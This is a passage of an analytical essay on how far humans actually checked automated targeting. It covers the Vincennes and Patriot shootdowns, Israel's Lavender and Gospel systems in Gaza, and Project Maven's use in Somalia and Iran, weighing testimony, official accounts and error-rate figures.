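In the questionnaire that followed the aircraft task, the West Point cadets were more likely than the young civilians to say that AI has many benefits, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the civilians those who agreed were ahead by 27 points. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, in which military respondents similarly trusted AI in theory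 but took a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it.

People's stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use its advice. In the analysis that covered both cadets and civilians, a person's opinion of AI did not predict whether they would follow the algorithm when it was wrong, although the cadets, as a group, were more sceptical and followed wrong advice less often. In the larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn, opinions mattered mainly in combination with how the algorithm was described. People with above-average trust in AI switched more often if they had read that the algorithm was extensively tested. An army that wanted careful checkers would do better to test whether candidates object to wrong labels than to ask their opinion of AI.

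## Accident inquiries: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Accident inquiries, unlike the experiments, examine decisions that killed people. If a weapon records its own data, investigators can compare what the screens showed with what the crew believed. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew selected their target themselves, at level 1 of the five-level scale. The Patriot software selected the targets, and the crews worked at level 3 or 4.

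### What the Vincennes's computers had recorded

Accounts of the Vincennes disagree about Aegis, the ship's combat system, which connects a powerful radar to computers and displays. Some say Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew ignored the identification. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* describes an early fear among senior naval officers that Aegis had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and reported in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in comments included in the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to do this.

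Aegis recorded data suggesting that the aircraft was an airliner. The aircraft climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. Its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, sent only a Mode III code. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, but military ones can too, so the code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. Aegis never recorded a reply from Flight 655 in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian fighters.

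Operators entered the labels on the screens. One marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off, as standing orders required for every flight from Iran. Aegis could apply such a label automatically, but only to aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. Another operator later tagged the aircraft "F-14", a fighter that Iran flew. The large display then showed that operator's guess in the same way as the radar data.

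### How the crew came to see a fighter

The F-14 label probably began with a transponder reader that had to be adjusted by hand. The officers' identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force shared with airlines, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the separate reader kept receiving signals from near the airfield until somebody adjusted it. It showed a Mode II code that the crew knew from Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.

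The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of the aircraft to deciding to attack it. The aircraft was flying towards him, it had taken off 27 minutes later than any scheduled airline departure, and its pilot did not answer radio warnings, probably because he was not monitoring the distress frequency. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but let the aircraft pass that point while he waited for more evidence.

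At about 15 miles, a crew member began reporting over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, though his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own console. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude. He could have called it up on his console, but he was using that to follow the gunboats and relied on his officers for information about aircraft.

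Navy medical specialists suggested that the man giving these reports had unconsciously made the evidence fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They arrived after the hearings had closed, so they were interpreting testimony they had not heard. Fogarty also allowed that the man might simply have misread his console and swapped distance and altitude.

Rogers then turned the firing key, but a launch also required action by two other men. One had to select a weapon, and he repeatedly pressed "engage" while the system was prompting him to choose one. The other had to authorise firing. The missiles left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. Any of the three could have prevented the launch by doing nothing, but they all relied on the same mistaken identification.

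The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which error mattered most. Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe considered neither the F-14 label nor the false descent decisive. Without the label, he argued, the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" approaching during a battle, and it could have attacked even from 13,000 feet.

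If Crowe is right, the standing order that required the crew to assume every flight from Iran was hostile did more harm than the mistaken F-14 label. Under that order, Rogers needed proof that this flight was harmless. Its steady climb and Mode III code were not proof, because an attacker could have shown both.

Two men on the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, correctly concluded from the same data that the aircraft was civilian. They read its altitude and transponder code and took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They recalled telling a superior, who did not remember hearing it. The Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, so its crew had an easier decision.

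### One minute to judge a false missile

Patriot batteries defend against aircraft and missiles from the ground. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes their software's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (level 3). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 4, or supervised autonomy).

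An RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, and the crew launched a missile.

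That wording suggests that a person approved the launch, which would be level 3, but the British summary does not give the battery's mode. FlightGlobal's (2004) description of the system as being in "autonomous mode" is misleading, because the British findings use "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, while its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Level 4 remains possible, because the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure in the war as "largely automatic".

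The British board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. At level 3 the crew could therefore have saved the aircraft by hesitating, but at level 4 they would have had to intervene, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Several earlier problems made the false classification likely. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on weapons from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have matched the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery crew's training had also concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting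 false alarms.

US Central Command gave most weight to the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found no negligence and said that the crew had followed the rules. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, even though the procedure treated it as important evidence.

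### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted each target checked again before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, this safeguard contributed to the next accident.

Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an attack, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, its missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

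Nobody knowingly approved this launch or selected the F/A-18 as a target. Yet an inspector could easily have classified the arrangement as level 3. While the launchers were on standby, the battery could not attack without an operator. The order to make them ready removed that protection and put the battery at level 4. Requiring a human action before every launch would not have prevented the accident, because a person did act. To prevent it, the rule would have had to require a decision about a particular target.

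An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not called off the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and attributes it to hindsight, since the evidence looks much clearer to investigators than it did to a crew who believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile.

### The three shootdowns compared

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 3 on the British account, possibly 4 | 4 once the launchers were ready |
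| The person's task | Identify the aircraft and decide whether to attack | Judge the software's classification in about a minute | Decide when to ready the launchers, and stop a wrong attack |
| Information available | Correct altitude and transponder code on some consoles, wrong reports by voice | Wrong classification, no transponder reply, little view of other air traffic | A false missile track |
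| Main failures | Wrong identification, unchecked reports, a large display without altitude | Broad software criteria, faulty transponder, training to trust the system | False track, and an order with an effect its author did not intend |

Aegis and Patriot gave their users different kinds of information, which may be why the accidents seem to call for opposite remedies. Aegis showed an altitude, which an officer could compare with a spoken report. If the Vincennes's crew had believed their consoles over each other's reports, the airliner might have survived. Patriot showed a conclusion about what the object was. Its crews believed it, and friendly airmen died. The laboratory experiments found similar trouble when a machine supplied an answer instead of facts.

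The remedies also depend on where the correct information was. On the Vincennes it was already on board, so another look at a console could have exposed the false report that the aircraft was descending. The Tornado's crew and others in the coalition knew the aircraft's identity, but the Patriot battery had no working channel to receive that information. Looking longer at the same symbol would have helped the battery's operators only if the software changed its classification.

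None of this supports level 1 in itself. The accident with the most human control killed the most people of the three, though partly because the target was an airliner. In that accident, as in Kunar, where soldiers mistook girls cutting grass for fighters, people misjudged a target they had identified themselves.

### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes proposed after the Vincennes incident concerned screens and the organisation of the crew. Crowe suggested showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and giving the captain a way to separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially just before firing. Crist promised to correct the guidance to assume that every flight from Iran was an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank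 Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. The inquiry papers end in August 1988, so they do not show whether the Navy carried out these plans.

After the Tornado was shot down, the British board made twelve recommendations, including research into transponder failures and closer coordination of airspace. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command added a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The UK Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was implementing the recommendations.

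Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles during the campaign. Hawley reports that similar restrictions still applied in 2017, and points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission. The rule was safe in 2003 partly because no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came.

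The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to its engagement procedure and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not substantially lengthened their training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley says that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

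Hawley has a stake in this argument, because the Army did not act on a paper he wrote in 1992 warning about the use of Patriot's automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier warning to defend, also criticised the habit of trusting the software. Hawley is more pessimistic than the board about the remedy. A general asked him how to keep a crew alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom before one minute of panic. Hawley answers that people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and he doubts that anyone knows how much training would be enough. He still accepts a high level of automation against a mass of incoming missiles, which would overwhelm any crew.

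### From accidents to error rates

Inquiries are most useful for tracing how an error happened. Crowe first said publicly that Flight 655 was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One of the ship's controllers remembered 7,800 feet. The tapes showed that the aircraft reached that height only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Without the recording, investigators might have accepted a sincere but false memory. But the tapes did not record what Rogers and his main advisers did at their consoles.

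Two accidents are too few to establish how often Patriot makes such errors. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of real ballistic missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives eleven engagements, of which 18% were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The same two accidents can make the weapon look reckless or careful, depending on whether they are compared with engagements or flights. The board also judged that at least eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

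Neither figure measures how well the crews checked the software, because nobody investigates a launch that an operator rightly refused. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but only as anecdotes. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988, and American crews must have judged many of them correctly. To find out how much a human check helps, an armed force would have to record the wrong classifications its crews caught as well as those that ended in a shootdown.

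## Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel has not published such a record for the best-known wartime use of machine-made target lists, its bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The dispute is mainly about two programs. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender deals with people. The Israeli military and its critics agree that people approved the targets but disagree about how much those people checked.

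### From intelligence to a strike

According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, Israel's air force used to run out of targets after a few weeks of fighting. In 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build a bank of targets before the next war.

The Washington Post described the Gospel in a December 2024 investigation that the NZ Herald republished. The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Hundreds of algorithms search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media, and the Gospel combines their results. An analyst who queries it may get the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or rocket. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried rockets. An analyst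 vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during an operation in May 2021 the machine produced 100 in a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures compare how fast the army proposed targets, not how many it attacked.

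Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article for which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Developers gave the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned what they had in common. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

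In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, drawing on journalists' reports, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers who use it have confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and a large number of people whose status they don't know. Without confirmed civilians, they can find out how many civilians get a high score only if somebody investigates a sample of the high scorers.

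The officers described several steps between a high score and a strike. An analyst checked the name. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, then alerted a targeting officer when the person entered his family's home, and the officer marked the house for bombing. Staff checked the number of civilians they expected to kill against a limit, and chose a bomb. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, also mentions Fire Factory, a program that speeds up the planning of air strikes.

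### What the officers said about checking

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence. At its longest, the list had 37,000 names.

A senior officer called B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each name, checked dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". He only checked that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The army assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

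This check could not catch the most common error. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, who would also pass the check. B. needed separate evidence of who was using a phone to notice that it had changed hands. The program also flagged police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

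The 10% error rate is less certain than it appears in many retellings. A random sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate a rate to within a few percentage points, but the army's own staff decided what counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the test as checking whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the errors as people outside Hamas's military wing. A civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government might therefore count as correct by the first standard but as an error by the second. One source said that developers had included such workers in the training data as examples of Hamas operatives.

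Ten per cent of the 37,000 names, or 3,700, is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because the list changed constantly and nobody has published how many of the people on it the army attacked. The sample also came from an early stage of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

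The officers' accounts also differ on dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists at about the end of that period. Witnesses can easily confuse dates, but these dates determine how many attacks could have followed the 20-second check.

### The military's account

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects these claims. It describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. By its account, the Gospel suggests objects that may have a military use, and an analyst must independently check each suggestion against its sources. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander later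 decides whether to attack, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the likely harm to civilians.

An army spokesman also stressed that Lavender was a database to aid human analysis. Space War questioned whether this differs from a target list, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target and a database of suspected members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The dispute depends on whether the analyst looked for any information beyond the database, so the label does little to settle it.

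In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) suggests that the military is describing what the tools are for and how its procedure should work, while the officers are describing what they did under pressure. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. His reading plausibly reconciles much of the testimony, but the military also says that analysts always identify the targets themselves, which is a claim about practice as well as rules.

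Elliott also compares the accounts with the pace of the bombing. The air force said it had attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were available at any time. If one lawyer reviewed each target, they would have had about 17 minutes per target, and he considers diligent review at that pace implausible. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott relied too readily on unnamed sources.

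The pace is weak evidence about Lavender. According to the officers, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists more than a week after those 100 hours, so it was already in a hurry before anyone had permission to treat the system's output as an order. Some of the early targets were also probably in the target bank already.

### The Washington Post's findings

The Post's investigation supports parts of both accounts. According to the NZ Herald version, before the war analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and both a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. Vetting a recommendation from either program took between three minutes and five hours.

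A soldier told the Post that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. That person thought it acceptable to halve the intelligence work in wartime, but said that soldiers "sometimes cut all the work".

Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in a footnote when they conclude that early reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Their conclusion about seconds seems too strong. Three minutes is nine times as long as B.'s check, but a source in the same investigation also describes checking only that the target was male. Most likely, practice varied between units, weeks and kinds of target.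 One of +972's sources, who defended the system, said that verification was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander.

The army may have had time to check each name for longer than 20 seconds. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre around the clock. If each worked 12 hours, they had 3,600 working hours a day. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours of work, and checking them for an hour each would take 37,000 hours, or a little over ten days for the whole staff. It would have taken longer in practice, because the soldiers had other work too, including the Gospel's recommendations. Even so, the shortage of time seems to have come partly from the pace the army had set itself.

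The later approvals in the military's account may also have been a weaker check than they appear. An analyst could click on a prediction to see the information behind it. But the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so the commanders could not tell which findings needed a closer look. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew where a finding came from. An internal audit had found that some of the software for Arabic misunderstood important slang.

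### Who chose the risk

Sir David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had set the wrong rules, rather than because the machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against hasty conclusions, because Israel had not given outsiders independent access to its system.

B.'s testimony fits Omand's view well. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted for more names. An error rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the rate at another. In an invented example, 20,000 people score above 90, and 10% of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds 17,000 people, of whom 30% are civilians, because people with lower scores resemble known militants less closely. The longer list contains 7,100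 civilians, or 19% of the total, although nobody has changed the software.

Commanders also set the number of civilians the army could kill in an attack on one junior militant. Two of +972's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 in the first weeks. B. said it later fell to five, which made attacks on family homes difficult, and then rose again. The military denies using such categories and says it assesses each attack individually.

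Software could influence that assessment as well. A soldier told the Post about a plan to bomb some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many residents remained by comparing the number of phones connecting to a nearby mobile mast with the normal population. A building got a green light if the estimate was 25% or less of normal, and a commander then decided whether to bomb it. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out, so a full building could still get a green light.

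Senior commanders did not make all of these choices. One officer told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought it was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

Omand and Kahn and colleagues are therefore right to focus on the people who set the rules, but this does not refute the officers who described human review as a rubber stamp. If the analyst adds almost nothing, the person who sets the threshold has made most of the decision. That person accepts that a proportion of targets will be wrong without knowing which ones, but the law requires each target to be verified.

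B. defended the arrangement. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger can distort judgement, but knowing whether Lavender made fewer mistakes than grieving officers would require comparing the two on the same cases, and no one has published such a comparison.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

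The strongest new evidence is about the data available to the army. Abraham reported in 2025 that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to monitor Palestinians' phone calls before choosing targets for air strikes. In November 2026 he and Harry Davies reported, from leaked documents, that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition soon after the war began. Truthout, an outlet that campaigns against Israel's conduct, summarises both reports in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*. The documents fit the Post's account of soldiers who used facial recognition to trace people Lavender had flagged, but they do not show how long an analyst spent on each name.

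Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, made the documentary *NAZA* with Rachel Szor. It includes testimony from 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and premiered in Venice in September 2026. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026), the directors had already published some of the accounts in their earlier investigations, so the 24 witnesses cannot simply be added to the six from 2024 as independent confirmation.

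The military objected that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities, roles or involvement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims*. This fairly limits what outsiders can conclude. But the Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so a truthful witness would have good reason to remain anonymous.

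The IDF updated its explanation in October 2026 but still gives no figures for checking times, error rates or rejected suggestions. No independent party has audited Lavender's error rate. Wood and colleagues note that information about the program still comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

### Level 2 or level 3

If the military's account is right, the practice belongs at level 2, because a program draws attention to people or buildings, and an analyst compares the evidence and chooses which to put forward as targets. Calling Lavender a database would not move it to level 1 if the program had already sorted likely militants from everyone else.

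If B.'s account is right, the practice was at level 3. He received one name and confirmed it in seconds, with no alternatives to compare. Formally, he had more power than a supervisor at level 4, because nobody would be killed unless he approved. But the difference was small in effect, because he was expected to approve every man on the list and had no evidence that would let him recognise a civilian.

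Both accounts could be true of different attacks. The army's own records could show which was more common.

| Record | If analysts compared evidence | If they only confirmed names |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened for each name | Reports independent of Lavender's data | Lavender's entry and a voice recording |
| Names rejected | For varied reasons, and more often after the threshold fell | Almost all women |
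| Time spent | Longer when the evidence conflicted | Much the same for every man |

The reasons for rejecting targets would be the most informative evidence. A record of opened files is weaker evidence, because people can open a file without taking it in, as in the spacecraft experiment. According to Elliott, Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software had proposed, but gives no number.

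Investigators would also need to know what happened when Where's Daddy? sent an alert and no officer responded. According to most of the testimony, an officer had to mark the house, so an unanswered alert would not have led to an attack. But B. also said that his unit put everything into automated systems and that a man became a target as soon as he was at home. If a strike could go ahead without a further decision, the arrangement had moved to level 4.

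Records of the dead may be less useful than records of the checks. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a fiercely anti-Israeli report by Turkey's state broadcaster, relays a claim by +972 that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. If that is true, a man killed because he had borrowed a phone would appear in the army's files as one of Lavender's successes. Somebody would have to establish independently who he was to find the error.

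## The Maven system in American operations

The United States began using AI to look for targets years before the war in Gaza. Project Maven started in 2017 as a narrow experiment. According to Newsmax, military analysts were searching drone video frame by frame for objects that might appear only briefly, and the Pentagon wanted software that could find them. Maven has since become central to American targeting, and commanders used it heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

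### What Maven does

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of Maven. One is a set of computer vision models, which developers trained on huge amounts of drone and satellite imagery to recognise people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, a single display made by Palantir that combines drone video, radar, satellite pictures and text. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that more than 179 data feeds now flow into the Smart System (*How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026). Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from her book *Project Maven*.

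Newsmax describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed what Maven does after detecting a threat. The software weighed the available aircraft and weapons and gave a commander options for how to strike, much like the ranked weapons in the Air Force's July trial. A commander who chooses between two aircraft for vehicle 17 is deciding how to attack a target that has already been chosen. Descriptions of Maven as "presenting options" therefore don't show that it works at level 2, where a person chooses among targets.

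Large language models later let people question Maven in ordinary English. In the war with Iran, Anthropic's Claude provided this capability. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, calls Claude a decision-support system, not a weapon. Maven's other algorithms identify potential targets, and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* likewise reports that Claude does not directly create targets, though it helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. This distinction matters less than it seems when there are thousands of candidates, because the order of the list largely determines which entries anyone reads.

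Google was Maven's first contractor. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company let the contract expire. Palantir replaced Google, either after Google's exit in 2018, according to Shabibi, or in 2024, according to Newsmax. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

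### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure in Maven's favour comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Probasco, write that the corps needed only twenty people using Maven to perform about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets with more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Kahn and colleagues add that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may be the same saving stated twice, since going from 2,000 people to 20 is also a reduction by a factor of 100. If the two savings were separate, the corps would have needed only one ten-thousandth of the working hours, and "comparable" would be an odd description of its performance.

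The comparison counts staff but doesn't show how many of the chosen targets were wrong, or how many the twenty people would have rejected if they had looked longer. The conditions were also very different, because the 2003 cell supported a real invasion against an enemy who was trying to hide. Networks, drones and satellites improved greatly over the next twenty years, which would have saved some labour even without AI. Some of the 2,000 people may also have done work, such as preparing imagery, that other organisations now do before the data reaches Maven.

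Maven let twenty people do the work of two thousand, but it was apparently worse than a trained person at recognising a tank. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the corps's analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's models may have improved considerably since those tests.

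Even these figures leave out the error that matters most to civilians, which is mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military target. Suppose 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles are on the same roads, and Maven finds 60 of the tanks. If it also labels 1% of the civilian vehicles as tanks, its list contains 70 entries, of which 10 are wrong. If it mislabels 5% of them, the list contains 110 entries, of which 50 are wrong. The recognition rate for tanks is 60% in both cases, but nearly half the entries on the second list are civilian vehicles, which may not be attacked.

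### Somalia after December 2017

In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. By then the United States had been fighting a largely covert campaign against the armed group Al Shabaab for more than a decade. Developers had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk.

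In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian casualties, and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for those in the last row, which are deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
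|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, lowest estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike, lowest estimate | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

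The share of strikes that harmed civilians is the better measure of accuracy, but the counts are small, at about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four.

Shabibi names several other changes from the same period. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that commanders be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command authorise strikes and used private contractors more widely. Because the declaration came before December 2017, the "before" period includes some months under looser rules, which makes the comparison still harder to interpret.

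Later strike counts suggest that the president's policy mattered more than the software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 attacks in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term. The Pentagon kept Maven under Biden, yet the number of strikes fell by three quarters. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations, also based on Airwars data. That investigation linked civilian casualties to the American rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept.

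Maven could still have contributed to the rise in attacks, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But according to Manson's book, the first models detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models had been trained on video from there. If they performed nearly that badly, though, they are unlikely to have found enough targets to more than double the number of strikes.

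To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that this makes firm conclusions almost impossible. His narrower claim in the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is sound. He finds no evidence that Maven has delivered the reduced harm or more accurate targeting that its advocates promised. A Palantir spokesperson answered, without offering figures, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

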